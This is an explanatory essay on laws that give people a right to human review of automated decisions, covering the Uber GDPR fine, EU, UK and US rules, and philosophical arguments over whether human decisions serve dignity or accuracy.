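# The Right to Human Intervention in Automated Decisions: Dignity for the Individual and Accuracy for Everyone Else

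## What the law requires when a machine decides about a person

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which software produces the outcome, using either a simple rule or a trained statistical model. Banks use software this way to refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, welfare offices to flag claims and online platforms to close accounts. Many laws give the person a right to human intervention, which is a right to have a human examine the decision, with the power to change it. This right is one kind of human-in-the-loop requirement, which is any legal duty to involve a human in an automated decision, before or after it takes effect. Defenders of the right usually justify it by appealing to human dignity. Critics answer that people who check a good model can add more mistakes than they remove, and that others then bear part of the harm.

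### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber 824,990,000 euros for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts with no human involved. The authority was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger, the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

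The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, took a collective complaint from more than 170 drivers to the French regulator, the CNIL. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation, which covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

The Dutch data protection authority found two of Uber's practices unlawful. Software temporarily suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Software also suspended accounts when customers' ratings fell too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". A driver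 with a blocked account cannot earn anything through Uber. The Dutch authority also held that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adds that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and that no court has yet given a final ruling.

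Uber rejects the decision and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it did not permanently close accounts for fraud without human review. The authority found that software sometimes made the decision to deactivate drivers permanently over their ratings, but Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports a weaker claim, that Uber *no longer* closes accounts permanently by automated systems alone, though that may be a journalist's paraphrase. The appeal will presumably have to settle whether software made any of the permanent decisions.

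Uber also argues that few drivers suffered, citing the 126 in Europe who lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, and the authority has not published its own total, so outsiders cannot easily judge the scale of the practice. In any case, the authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover.

The violation lies in how Uber made its decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue, has no exception for accurate software, so a system that suspended only actual fraudsters could still have violated it. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are this large.

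### Four forms of requirement

Laws that put a human into an automated decision differ in who brings the human in, and at what point.

A decision is solely automated when no human has a real influence on the outcome. A ban on such decisions requires an organisation to involve a human before the decision takes effect, whether or not the person affected has asked. The Dutch authority applied this rule to Uber.

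A right to opt out lets a person tell the organisation in advance not to use the machine, so that a human decides from the start. The machine still decides about everyone who does not opt out.

A right to review afterwards lets the machine's decision take effect first. A person who dislikes the result can then ask a human to check it and change it if it is wrong. Lawyers often mean this form when they speak of a right to human intervention.

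A duty to have a human check every case lets an organisation use the machine for everyone, but the output takes effect only after a human confirms it. This is close to a ban on fully automated decisions, and an organisation can often satisfy such a ban by adopting this check. The difference is that the duty specifies how the human must take part, which a ban leaves open.

How many cases a human sees depends on which form the law uses. Opt-outs and reviews cover only the people who ask, who may be a small and unusual group, while bans and universal checks cover everyone, including people whose cases the machine got right. Statutes mix these forms, and some legal scholars would replace them all with a guarantee about the quality of the machine.

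### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or work performance. A decision has legal effects if, for example, it cancels a contract or refuses a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human involved.

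An organisation may still decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must offer safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must itself lay down suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require these to include human intervention. Decisions under any of the exceptions may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

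The GDPR bans organisations from automating certain decisions, and the right to human intervention is part of the exceptions to that ban. An organisation that no exception covers must not automate the decision. One that relies on a contract or on consent may automate it, but must provide a human review to anyone who asks.

It was unclear at first whether the opening words amount to a ban, because the article speaks of a "right". If people had to invoke that right, a company could automate freely until somebody objected. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, rejected that reading in its 2017 guidelines (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). It treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies without any action by the person affected. The Board endorsed the guidelines in May 2018, and the Dutch authority applied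 the same reading to Uber.

People can contest a decision only if they know a machine made it. Other articles of the GDPR therefore require organisations to disclose solely automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in case C-203/22, that this means explaining the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must take that claim to the regulator or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. Three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that met this standard.

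Legal limits on automated decisions predate the internet economy. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing alone, and a parallel sentence covered administrative and private decisions. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended this into a general right against automated individual decisions, aimed at systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applicable since May 2018, kept the rule and added explicit references to profiling. Regulators now apply its wording to driver-management software.

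### What counts as "solely"

Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If any human contact took a decision outside Article 22, a company could escape the ban by paying someone to click "approve". The Working Party anticipated this and wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data before deciding. If the reviewer passes every score along unread, the decision is still solely automated.

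The Court of Justice extended the same reasoning in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders, who then accept or refuse the application. SCHUFA could say that the lender made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court closed this gap by treating the calculation of the score as an automated decision in its own right wherever the lender "draws strongly" on it. A human at the end of the process therefore makes little difference if the agency's score has in effect settled the matter.

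The judgment gives no percentage for what counts as "strong", and a percentage would probably not answer the question. A loan officer who follows the score in 97 cases out of 100 may be passing it along unread, or may be reading each file with care and finding that the score is usually right. The rate of agreement is the same in both cases, so a regulator has to look at what else the officer knew, how long the officer spent on each file, and whether the officer could depart from the score without trouble. As the machine gets more accurate, it becomes harder to tell a conscientious reviewer from one who approves every score unread.

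### The pending changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The article's opening would have changed from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions to a statement that an organisation may make such decisions, provided that one of the three exceptions applies. The exceptions would have stayed much the same.

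The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception. On a strict reading, a decision by software alone is not "necessary" for a contract if a human could have made it, and a human nearly always could. The proposal would let the organisation automate the decision even if a human could make it.

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, appears from the drafts leading up to its negotiating position of 21 October 2026 to have pulled back from the first change but kept the substance of the second. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, noticed the retreat early. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22, and its *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present". By April that was only half true. The Council of the EU's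 *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the second compromise text, explains that the new draft preserves the prohibition with its limited exemptions and still frames the article as a right. But the note also describes a recital, a passage of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without software. The draft mandate of June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), takes the same approach and repeats the rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

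The loosened contract test may matter more than the wording of the first sentence. A lender with enough staff to read every application could still leave all the decisions to software, and a refused applicant would have to ask afterwards for a human to review the decision. For contracts, the rule would become less of a ban and more of a right to review.

None of this is law yet, and as of December 2026 Article 22 still applies as adopted in 2016. Ambassadors failed to reach agreement on 7 October but did so two weeks later, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The European Parliament, which has more than 1,000 amendments before it, must settle its position before negotiations can start. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects that in February 2027.

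### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of such systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it.

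This is mostly a duty to make human control possible. It requires people to check each case only when a system identifies a person remotely by face or another bodily feature. No one may then act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law may waive the second person for policing and border control.

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to anyone who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect from a decision that relied on a high-risk system. They can ask the organisation what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, this right covers decisions in which a human took part. It offers less than Article 22 in that the organisation must explain the decision but does not have to review or change it.

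Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest starting date for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amending law on 29 June 2026, and the new dates have been in force since July, as Cornelißen notes. The Commission's proposal delayed Article 14 directly. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on which systems are classified as high-risk, and the proposal delayed the classification rules too. Anyone seeking an explanation under Article 86 today would probably struggle to get one.

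### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposes to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Organisations may now make significant decisions this way without first finding an exception, although Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data. Article 22C obliges organisations to tell people about such decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. British law has therefore moved from a ban with exceptions to a general permission with a right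 to review afterwards. A British driver in the position of Uber's French drivers could still demand human intervention, but usually only after losing the account.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, but states have begun to write their own. California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in 2025, with duties that start on 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about credit, housing, employment and health care. They are unusually specific about what counts as human involvement. The human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

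California also has the clearest example of a right to opt out, since consumers can tell a business not to use the technology on them. But in many cases a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The two options differ a good deal in practice, although the regulator apparently regards them as rough substitutes. Under the appeal option, the machine decides about everyone first, and the human sees only the people who lost and complained.

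The state has a separate law for the workplace. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, after vetoing SB 7, an earlier bill on the same subject, in October 2025. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied primarily on the system, a human reviewer would have had to gather and weigh other evidence.

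Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, gave people the right to appeal adverse decisions in areas such as lending and employment. The appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible", and the organisation could withhold the appeal where delay might put the person's life or safety at risk. In 2025 legislators delayed the act's start from February 2026 to June 2026, and they continued to revise it, so the 2024 wording shows how they draft such a right but is a weaker guide to what a Colorado resident can demand today.

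### Counting the mistakes

These laws specify who must take part in a decision but contain little about how often the decision should be right. Determining whether human involvement helps requires counting errors. A system that flags people can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person it flags who lacks the trait in question, and a false negative is a person it misses who has the trait. The total error is the number of wrong decisions across everyone the system decides about, after any human review.

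Suppose a platform has 10,000 drivers, of whom 200 commit fraud, and software decides whom to suspend. The numbers are invented.

| | Software suspends | Software does not suspend | All drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committed fraud | 160 | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Did not commit fraud | 80 (false positives) | 9,720 | 9,800 |
| All drivers | 240 | 9,760 | 10,000 |

With no human review, the total error is 80 + 40 = 120, and the software is right about 98.8 percent of drivers. Yet 80 of the 240 drivers it suspends, one in three, did nothing wrong. The platform will tend to quote the overall accuracy, while a wrongly suspended driver has good reason to care about the share of suspensions that are mistaken. The total error also counts each mistake equally, though losing one's income may well be worse than a fraud that goes unnoticed for another month.

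A person who hears appeals from suspended drivers may restore an honest driver's income, but may also believe some of the 160 who cheated, and passengers then pay for more needless detours. If the reviewer reinstates more cheaters than honest drivers, the total number of errors rises, even though every driver who won an appeal is better off.

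## Why a human decision might matter for a person's dignity

If software correctly suspends a driver for fraud, the driver has no complaint about accuracy. Defenders of the right to human intervention think the driver may still have a complaint about dignity, but they mean several different things by the word. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) refuses to argue from the word alone. He cites Schopenhauer's jibe that dignity is "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists", and a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses.

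His complaint is fair, but people who appeal to "dignity" may be making at least five more definite claims. They may want a hearing, reasons for the decision, or judgment on their own merits. They may not want an organisation to treat them as objects, or they may want a judge who could be in their position and who must answer for the result. Some of these claims would no longer apply if the software were good enough, but others would remain however good it became.

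### A hearing that changes nothing

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court decided what hearing the government must give people before stopping their disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden of more procedure on the government. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that the Court had treated accuracy as the only purpose of a hearing. He later set out what he called a dignitary theory of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

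Mashaw starts from people's need to explain and justify what they have done. An official who decides about them without listening takes away that chance, and with it some of their self-worth. They suffer this loss even if their explanation would have changed nothing, so a correct result does not make up for it. This argument supports a human decision only if one also assumes that only a human can listen. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+ comes close to assuming this. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, reports that it protects people from significant decisions made solely by automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

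Huq doubts that the law values personal participation for its own sake. Most American criminal defendants use their right to counsel, which should be the best example of such participation, to have a lawyer speak for them. Those who represent themselves must follow formal rules that keep them at a distance from the judge. He adds that a criminal court may baffle an unschooled defendant about as much as an algorithm would. He also suspects that the wish for a human listener is a habit of our time. Our children may find ordinary what feels dehumanising to us, and the demand may now be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

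The example of the lawyer shows only that people can delegate the speaking, since the lawyer still speaks to a judge or a jury. A defendant whose lawyer had to address an empty courtroom would have the complaint that Mashaw describes. It also does not matter much that attitudes may change, because many forms of respect rest on convention, and people are insulted when someone breaks the conventions they currently hold.

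Huq is more convincing when he describes what hearings are like. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank a person within minutes, discuss their failings in front of others, and dislike them for bad reasons or for none. If hearings are meant to protect people's sense of self-worth, a hearing that leaves them feeling smaller fails at its purpose. The dignity argument therefore depends partly on what affected people value and how reviewers treat them. It supports a right to an attentive hearing, which is more than most statutes promise.

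### Giving and receiving reasons

A person can have a long hearing and still not learn why they lost. The argument from reasons starts from the idea that anyone who uses power over a person owes them a justification. The person must be able to respond to that justification, which is why the legal theorist Frederick Schauer called giving reasons "a way of opening a conversation rather than forestalling one". Software can explain how a result came about by listing the inputs that lowered a score, but nobody in the exchange vouches that those inputs justify the result.

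The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas bases much of his case for the right on this difference. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he argues that the process of deciding matters even if machines reach better decisions. People need explanations that justify a decision, he says, and someone answerable for those explanations. He also values the reciprocity and solidarity possible between the person who decides and the person who has to live with the decision.

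Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, applies this thinking to appellate judges, and deliberately addresses the proposal that AI should replace them rather than assist them. Justice Stern, replying in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024), takes him to show that human judging promotes the rule of law in ways that algorithms cannot, and says this matches many judges' intuitions. Stern also reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judges "at least for the present". The qualification suggests that some of the resistance comes from doubts about today's machines. Tasioulas cannot rely on such doubts, because he wants an argument that would still hold if the machines improved.

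His argument is also strongest for appellate judging, because an appeal court's main product is a reasoned opinion. A bank that refuses someone a credit card has never produced one, whether or not it used software.

Huq makes a similar point about the state. Police stop people on thin explanations, the Supreme Court declines cases without saying why, and legislatures change people's rights without justifying each clause. A general requirement to give reasons would "choke the modern state". Where reasons do matter, he thinks automated decisions have them, because the designers supplied them when they chose what to predict and which data to use. An official cannot easily rewrite those reasons afterwards to suit the case. And if a person wants to know how a complex model reached its result, a second program may explain it better than a human reviewer could.

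But designers' reasons support a policy, and a sound policy can still be absurd when applied to one person. Huq himself retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. "One conscientious human being" looked into the result and found the error. The designers may have had excellent reasons for checking applicants' backgrounds, but none of those reasons justified refusing Taylor.

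Huq's answer to such cases is that the law often fixes in advance which facts matter. If the speed limit is 50 miles per hour, there is little point in explaining that the road was empty. But the facts on file can still be wrong, and the owner of a speeding car can still say that someone else was driving. Huq accepts that bad records are a problem, but he would rather repair the data for everyone than correct one file at a time, partly because he expects undeserving people to appeal as well.

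The argument from reasons therefore strongly supports giving the person an explanation and a way to correct the file. Neither strictly requires a human. Software could draft the kind of explanation the Court of Justice required in case C-203/22. A human is necessary only if the person is also entitled to have somebody take responsibility for the justification.

### Judgment as an individual

A lender may refuse an applicant who has never defaulted, because people with similar records often default. The applicant may feel that the lender is holding other people's defaults against them. One argument for human decisions is that respect for persons requires judging each by their own conduct and circumstances. On this argument, a human can consider the individual, whereas software sorts people by what they share with others. The GDPR's special mention of profiling seems to reflect this worry.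 American courts have expressed a similar one in refusing to hold defendants liable for accidents on "mathematical chances" alone.

Huq disputes the factual step. A designer can give a machine evidence about the individual, and a human can rely on a stereotype. If treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, as the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed, then software can do it, perhaps better than a tired official. Good human judgment also relies on generalisations. A loan officer who trusts a steady job history is generalising from earlier borrowers.

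He thinks what remains of the argument depends on the purpose of the decision. Some decisions, such as those about bail and parole, predict what a person will do, while others establish what a person did, to assign responsibility. He sees no obvious objection to using evidence about groups for predictions, and notes that governments rely on such evidence when they require seat belts or vaccinations.

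For decisions about the past, he borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner is out and believes, from that frequency alone, that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both have good grounds, but only the friend's evidence is sensitive to the truth, because the friend would have noticed if the screen had been another colour. The owner would still have believed it was blue.

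If the state punishes people on evidence like the owner's, their behaviour makes no difference to whether it punishes them, so the punishment cannot deter anyone. Such punishment also fits poorly with the ordinary practice of blaming people for what they did. Huq accepts this but gives it little weight. He argues that deterrence is the state's interest, so the individual has no standing to complain of its loss, and that most government uses of machine learning are for prediction anyway.

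Both halves of that answer look too quick. A seat-belt law puts the same small burden on everyone, while denying bail jails one person because of how others behaved. And people who cannot avoid punishment by behaving well have a grievance of their own, whatever the state loses. Uber's fraud suspensions were judgments about past conduct. If software suspends a driver because a location log shows a needless detour, its evidence is sensitive to what the driver did, which is not the case if it suspends the driver for resembling earlier cheats. If the imaginary platform suspended its 240 drivers because of such a resemblance, the 80 honest ones could have kept their accounts only by changing whom they resembled.

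That is a serious dignity complaint, but it is about the evidence. A human manager who suspended drivers because of the same resemblance would wrong them in the same way.

### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, the computer scientists Cen and Raghavan (2022) turn the demand for individual judgment into a standard a court could apply. They find "dignity" too malleable to use directly, so they draw on one strand of it, which they call dignity as recognition and which means respect for what is particular about each person. They argue that a decision-maker must not presume that a rule learned from data suits the person at hand, even if the rule is very accurate. Before harming someone, the decision-maker must take enough care to exclude the possibility that this person is an exception, and greater harm requires more care.

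Accuracy cannot settle whether a human decision matters, because it is an average. A model can be accurate overall and still misjudge a particular person. Its training data may have included few people like them, it may be too simple to capture their case, it may have been trained in one country and used in another, or it may lack the one fact that sets them apart. Humans also make rules that don't fit everyone, but different employers misjudge different applicants. If many employers buy the same screening software, they can all wrongly reject the same applicant.

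Cen and Raghavan ask for an assessment of the possible harm, a rule that takes enough account of the individual, and enough certainty to justify the harm. The last condition counters Huq's view that more individual evidence is the cure, because extra detail can lower certainty. If a hospital adds a patient's height and weight for every year of life to its model, fewer earlier patients will match, so the prediction will rest on less evidence. Some uncertainty would remain with any amount of data. Predicting a student's grades from those of similar students makes that student answerable for the others' performance, though the student may work harder or find a better tutor.

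Their most extreme example is a newborn whom the state might confine for life because it predicts the child will commit murder. Even a prediction that used every fact available at birth would not justify the confinement. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about death sentences in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), which required courts to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence before imposing such an irrevocable penalty.

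A decision can violate this right even when it is correct. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would sometimes choose the correct sentence, but would take no care over anyone's case. A careful decision-maker can also make a mistake without violating the right. The distinction matters in practice because many people can never prove a mistake, such as a defendant refused bail, who cannot show that they would have come to court.

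Cen and Raghavan allow the decision-maker to be a machine, and one that avoided imposing serious harm whenever its predictions were uncertain could meet their standard. They say, however, that a judge can take in an unexpected fact, such as a defendant's dependants, while most models have fixed inputs. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because language models can read any letter a person sends. The right to be an exception is probably the most workable of the dignity claims, and it leads to a duty of care that organisations could meet with or without a human reviewer.

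### People as objects

Kant held that one must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. The German Constitutional Court drew on a related idea of dignity in 2006, when it struck down a provision that allowed the military to shoot down a hijacked aircraft. The court reasoned that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as objects and depriving them of their rights. Critics of automation similarly argue that a system that ranks people handles them as bundles of attributes and never addresses them as persons with aims of their own. In their view, an organisation that leaves the decision to such a system treats people as things.

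Huq discusses the German ruling as a possible basis for individual judgment, but sees no reason why it should single out algorithms. He notes that the principle is flexible, since another writer has used it to defend mere participation. The facts of the case support his doubt. The statute left the order to shoot to a human, a government minister, and the Court still found that the decision would treat the passengers as objects because of what the state proposed to do to them.

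The better versions of the dignity claim concern what automation conveys. Shany, a professor of international law, records the complaint that algorithms lack empathy and replace people with their "data shadows". His essay for the Institute for Ethics in AI, *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, also argues that whoever decides another's fate stands above that person, so handing the decision to a machine may suggest, at least to some, that machines stand above people. Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, reads dignity as protection from dehumanisation and uses it to interpret the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights, which may then include a right to a human judge.

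The argument about rank is the weakest of these. Nobody thinks a traffic light outranks the drivers it stops, because everyone knows people installed it for a purpose. Uber's software likewise carried out Uber's policies, and the unequal relationship was between the company and its drivers. A driver could more plausibly complain that the company took away their income without thinking the decision worth a few minutes of anyone's time.

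Only a person can give attention, so the complaint does support human review, but not by a reviewer who clicks "approve" on hundreds of files a day. Huq could also reply that engineers who spend months reducing wrongful suspensions are giving drivers attention too, and to more of them. Whether that counts depends on whether respect can be given to a population or must be given to each person individually, and the two sides start from different assumptions about this.

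### A judge who could stand in one's place

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) seeks a defence of human judgment that would hold even if machines outperformed experts. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect arguments from human accuracy to "wear thin" as technology improves, so they start from democratic equality. In a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment under the same arrangements. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that they could one day be the defendant, and this possibility of exchanging roles makes the verdict an act of self-rule. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants, because a verdict from a machine that cannot stand trial or go to prison is not an act of self-rule, however accurate it is.

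In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect this to mercy. They argue that people show mercy because they can imagine the roles reversed, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate. Huq had already rejected mercy as a ground for the right because it is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as their due. He also observed that it has become rare even in criminal justice. But a person with no right to mercy can still have a right to ask someone capable of it. A prisoner is not entitled to a pardon, but would have good reason to protest if the state abolished the office that considers pardons.

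In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises the harder objection that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. If its purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never have to bear, for example, a machine with no income or neighbours to protect may not need that restraint. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer this objection only if self-rule is valuable in itself, so that people lose something when they stop judging one another, even if every verdict improves. That view is respectable, but nobody can prove it to someone who does not already share it.

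The argument also applies to fewer decisions than Article 22 does. Its model case is the criminal jury, in which citizens apply a law that binds them too. A company's appeals clerk does not govern alongside the drivers whose accounts the clerk reviews, and an official who investigates welfare claims may never need to make one. Role reversal is a good reason to keep human jurors, and perhaps human judges, but it gives little support for human review when a bank refuses someone a loan.

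Automation can also weaken accountability. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, warns that when many firms contribute to an AI system, victims may find no particular human responsible for the harm, which could erode their right to a remedy. The Uber fine shows that organisations can answer for their software, but Uber answered to a regulator, years later, and a driver does not learn from a fine why the account was deactivated. Huq would rely on audits, since he doubts that scattered individuals can use a legal right to correct an imbalance of power. An audit might well improve the system, but even if it showed that the software was excellent overall, the driver could still have no one to argue with, which is the loss Tasioulas means when he speaks of answerability.

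### Shany's case and Adams-Prassl's verdict

Shany starts from the practice of human rights law. A human right belongs to everyone, nobody can lose it, and states must protect it. He argues that new rights tend to gain acceptance through moral claims, an analysis of the problem that includes costs and benefits, and broad political support. The moral claims he collects for a right to a human decision include most of those above, along with fears of arbitrary power and discrimination. He also finds the right well beyond Europe, in China's 2021 data protection law and in an African Union convention that entered into force in 2023, and concludes that it is well on its way to becoming a human right.

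This is good evidence that legislators in very different countries find the idea attractive, but it does not show that they are right. Shany said explicitly in a 2023 talk on the subject that his work describes how such rights have won acceptance and offers no new theory of how to justify them. Huq could therefore accept the whole survey without changing his argument.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) considers the motives for Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and finds that the right "has failed on all counts". Unlike Huq, who denies that dignity gives a reason for the right, Adams-Prassl still wants the law to protect human agency, but he thinks that putting a human into each decision no longer does so. A person could hold that every driver deserves a hearing and still agree with him that Article 22 seldom provides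 one worth having. Both Huq and Adams-Prassl would replace the right with other guarantees.

The dignity claims are also hard to limit. According to the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, which grounds the right in dignity, moral reasons and democratic values in turn, the right "may give us considerably more than we bargained for". If a person always deserves a decision by a human who can grasp moral reasons, speed cameras and automatic late fees are suspect too. Most defenders avoid this by limiting the right to important decisions. That limit is sensible, but accepting it means conceding that the claim must be weighed against cost and convenience.

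### Whether dignity can be weighed

Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable. In the hijacking judgment, the Court therefore would not let the lives of people on the ground justify killing innocent passengers. If the right to a human decision had the same standing, an organisation would have to provide a human even if it knew that the human would make more mistakes. The harm to people who suffered from those mistakes could not justify refusing the person who asked.

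Existing law does not treat the right to human intervention as absolute, since Article 22 has exceptions and one of them does not guarantee human intervention. Shany, who wants the right to become a human right, notes that most human rights are not absolute and can yield to the rights of others. Cen and Raghavan build the same limit into their procedure for contesting decisions. A person first shows that the decision-maker neglected harm, individual circumstances or uncertainty. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or inflicted "disproportionate harm on other parties", and the person can then propose an alternative that avoids both.

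Even someone who believes that dignity is absolute has to ration the time spent respecting it. A reviewer who spends an hour carefully reviewing one driver's case has an hour less for the next driver, who has the same claim to a careful review.

If dignity can be weighed, it may count both for and against human review. Suppose a human must check all 10,000 drivers on the imaginary platform, including the 9,720 honest ones the software correctly cleared. If the reviewer wrongly suspends one in every hundred of these, about 97 honest drivers lose accounts they would have kept under the software alone. That is more than the 80 the software wrongly suspended.

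Honest drivers whom a reviewer wrongly suspends can complain that they did nothing wrong, but whether they also have a dignity complaint depends on which claim about dignity is applied. If the reviewer listened to them, gave reasons and answered for the result, they have had everything that Mashaw or Tasioulas could ask for. On Cen and Raghavan's standard they may well have a complaint, because a platform that knew its reviewers would wrongly suspend more honest drivers than its software did, and used them anyway, can hardly say that it took due care. If only suspended drivers get a review, the harm from a mistaken reinstatement falls on passengers. That harm should count, but nobody has judged the passengers.

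Huq argues that a mistake wrongs someone only if the system that made it was flawed, since criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt and so accept that they will convict some innocent people. He uses this principle to answer people like Catherine Taylor, whom a machine misjudged, but it also protects people misjudged by human reviewers. If an organisation knowingly uses a less accurate procedure than one it has available, the people it misjudges can call the system flawed. Shany allows for such claims when he writes that people may have good reasons to insist on AI that meets higher-than-human standards, for example in health care or to get public benefits promptly. A defender of human review would have to argue that treating people better can justify a higher error rate, and say how much higher.

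Huq also suggests that machines may sometimes treat people with more dignity than humans do. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it "easier to talk to" because they did not feel judged, and he thinks an automated system might spare welfare claimants some of the stigma of asking an official for help. The Woebot example is weak support, since its users chose to talk to it and it made no decisions about them. The welfare example is stronger, because a claimant may well prefer filling in a form to describing debts or an illness to a stranger.

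This preference is an argument against laws that send every case to a human, because they force people to deal with a human even when they would rather not. It is a much weaker argument against review on request, though a claimant whom the software has wrongly refused may still have to choose between giving up the money and facing the embarrassment of asking a person for it.

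## How people experience human and machine decisions

Researchers have used surveys and experiments to test whether people would rather explain their debts to an official or to a form, which is partly a question of fact. Advocates of human review tend to assume that people prefer the official. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of policy submissions about contesting algorithmic decisions, says human review is arguably a way to "uphold human dignity", but notes that few submissions considered whether existing kinds of review would suit such decisions.

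People who ask for a human may want a human to decide, a chance to speak, or a correct result. If they only want a correct result, a more accurate machine could satisfy them.

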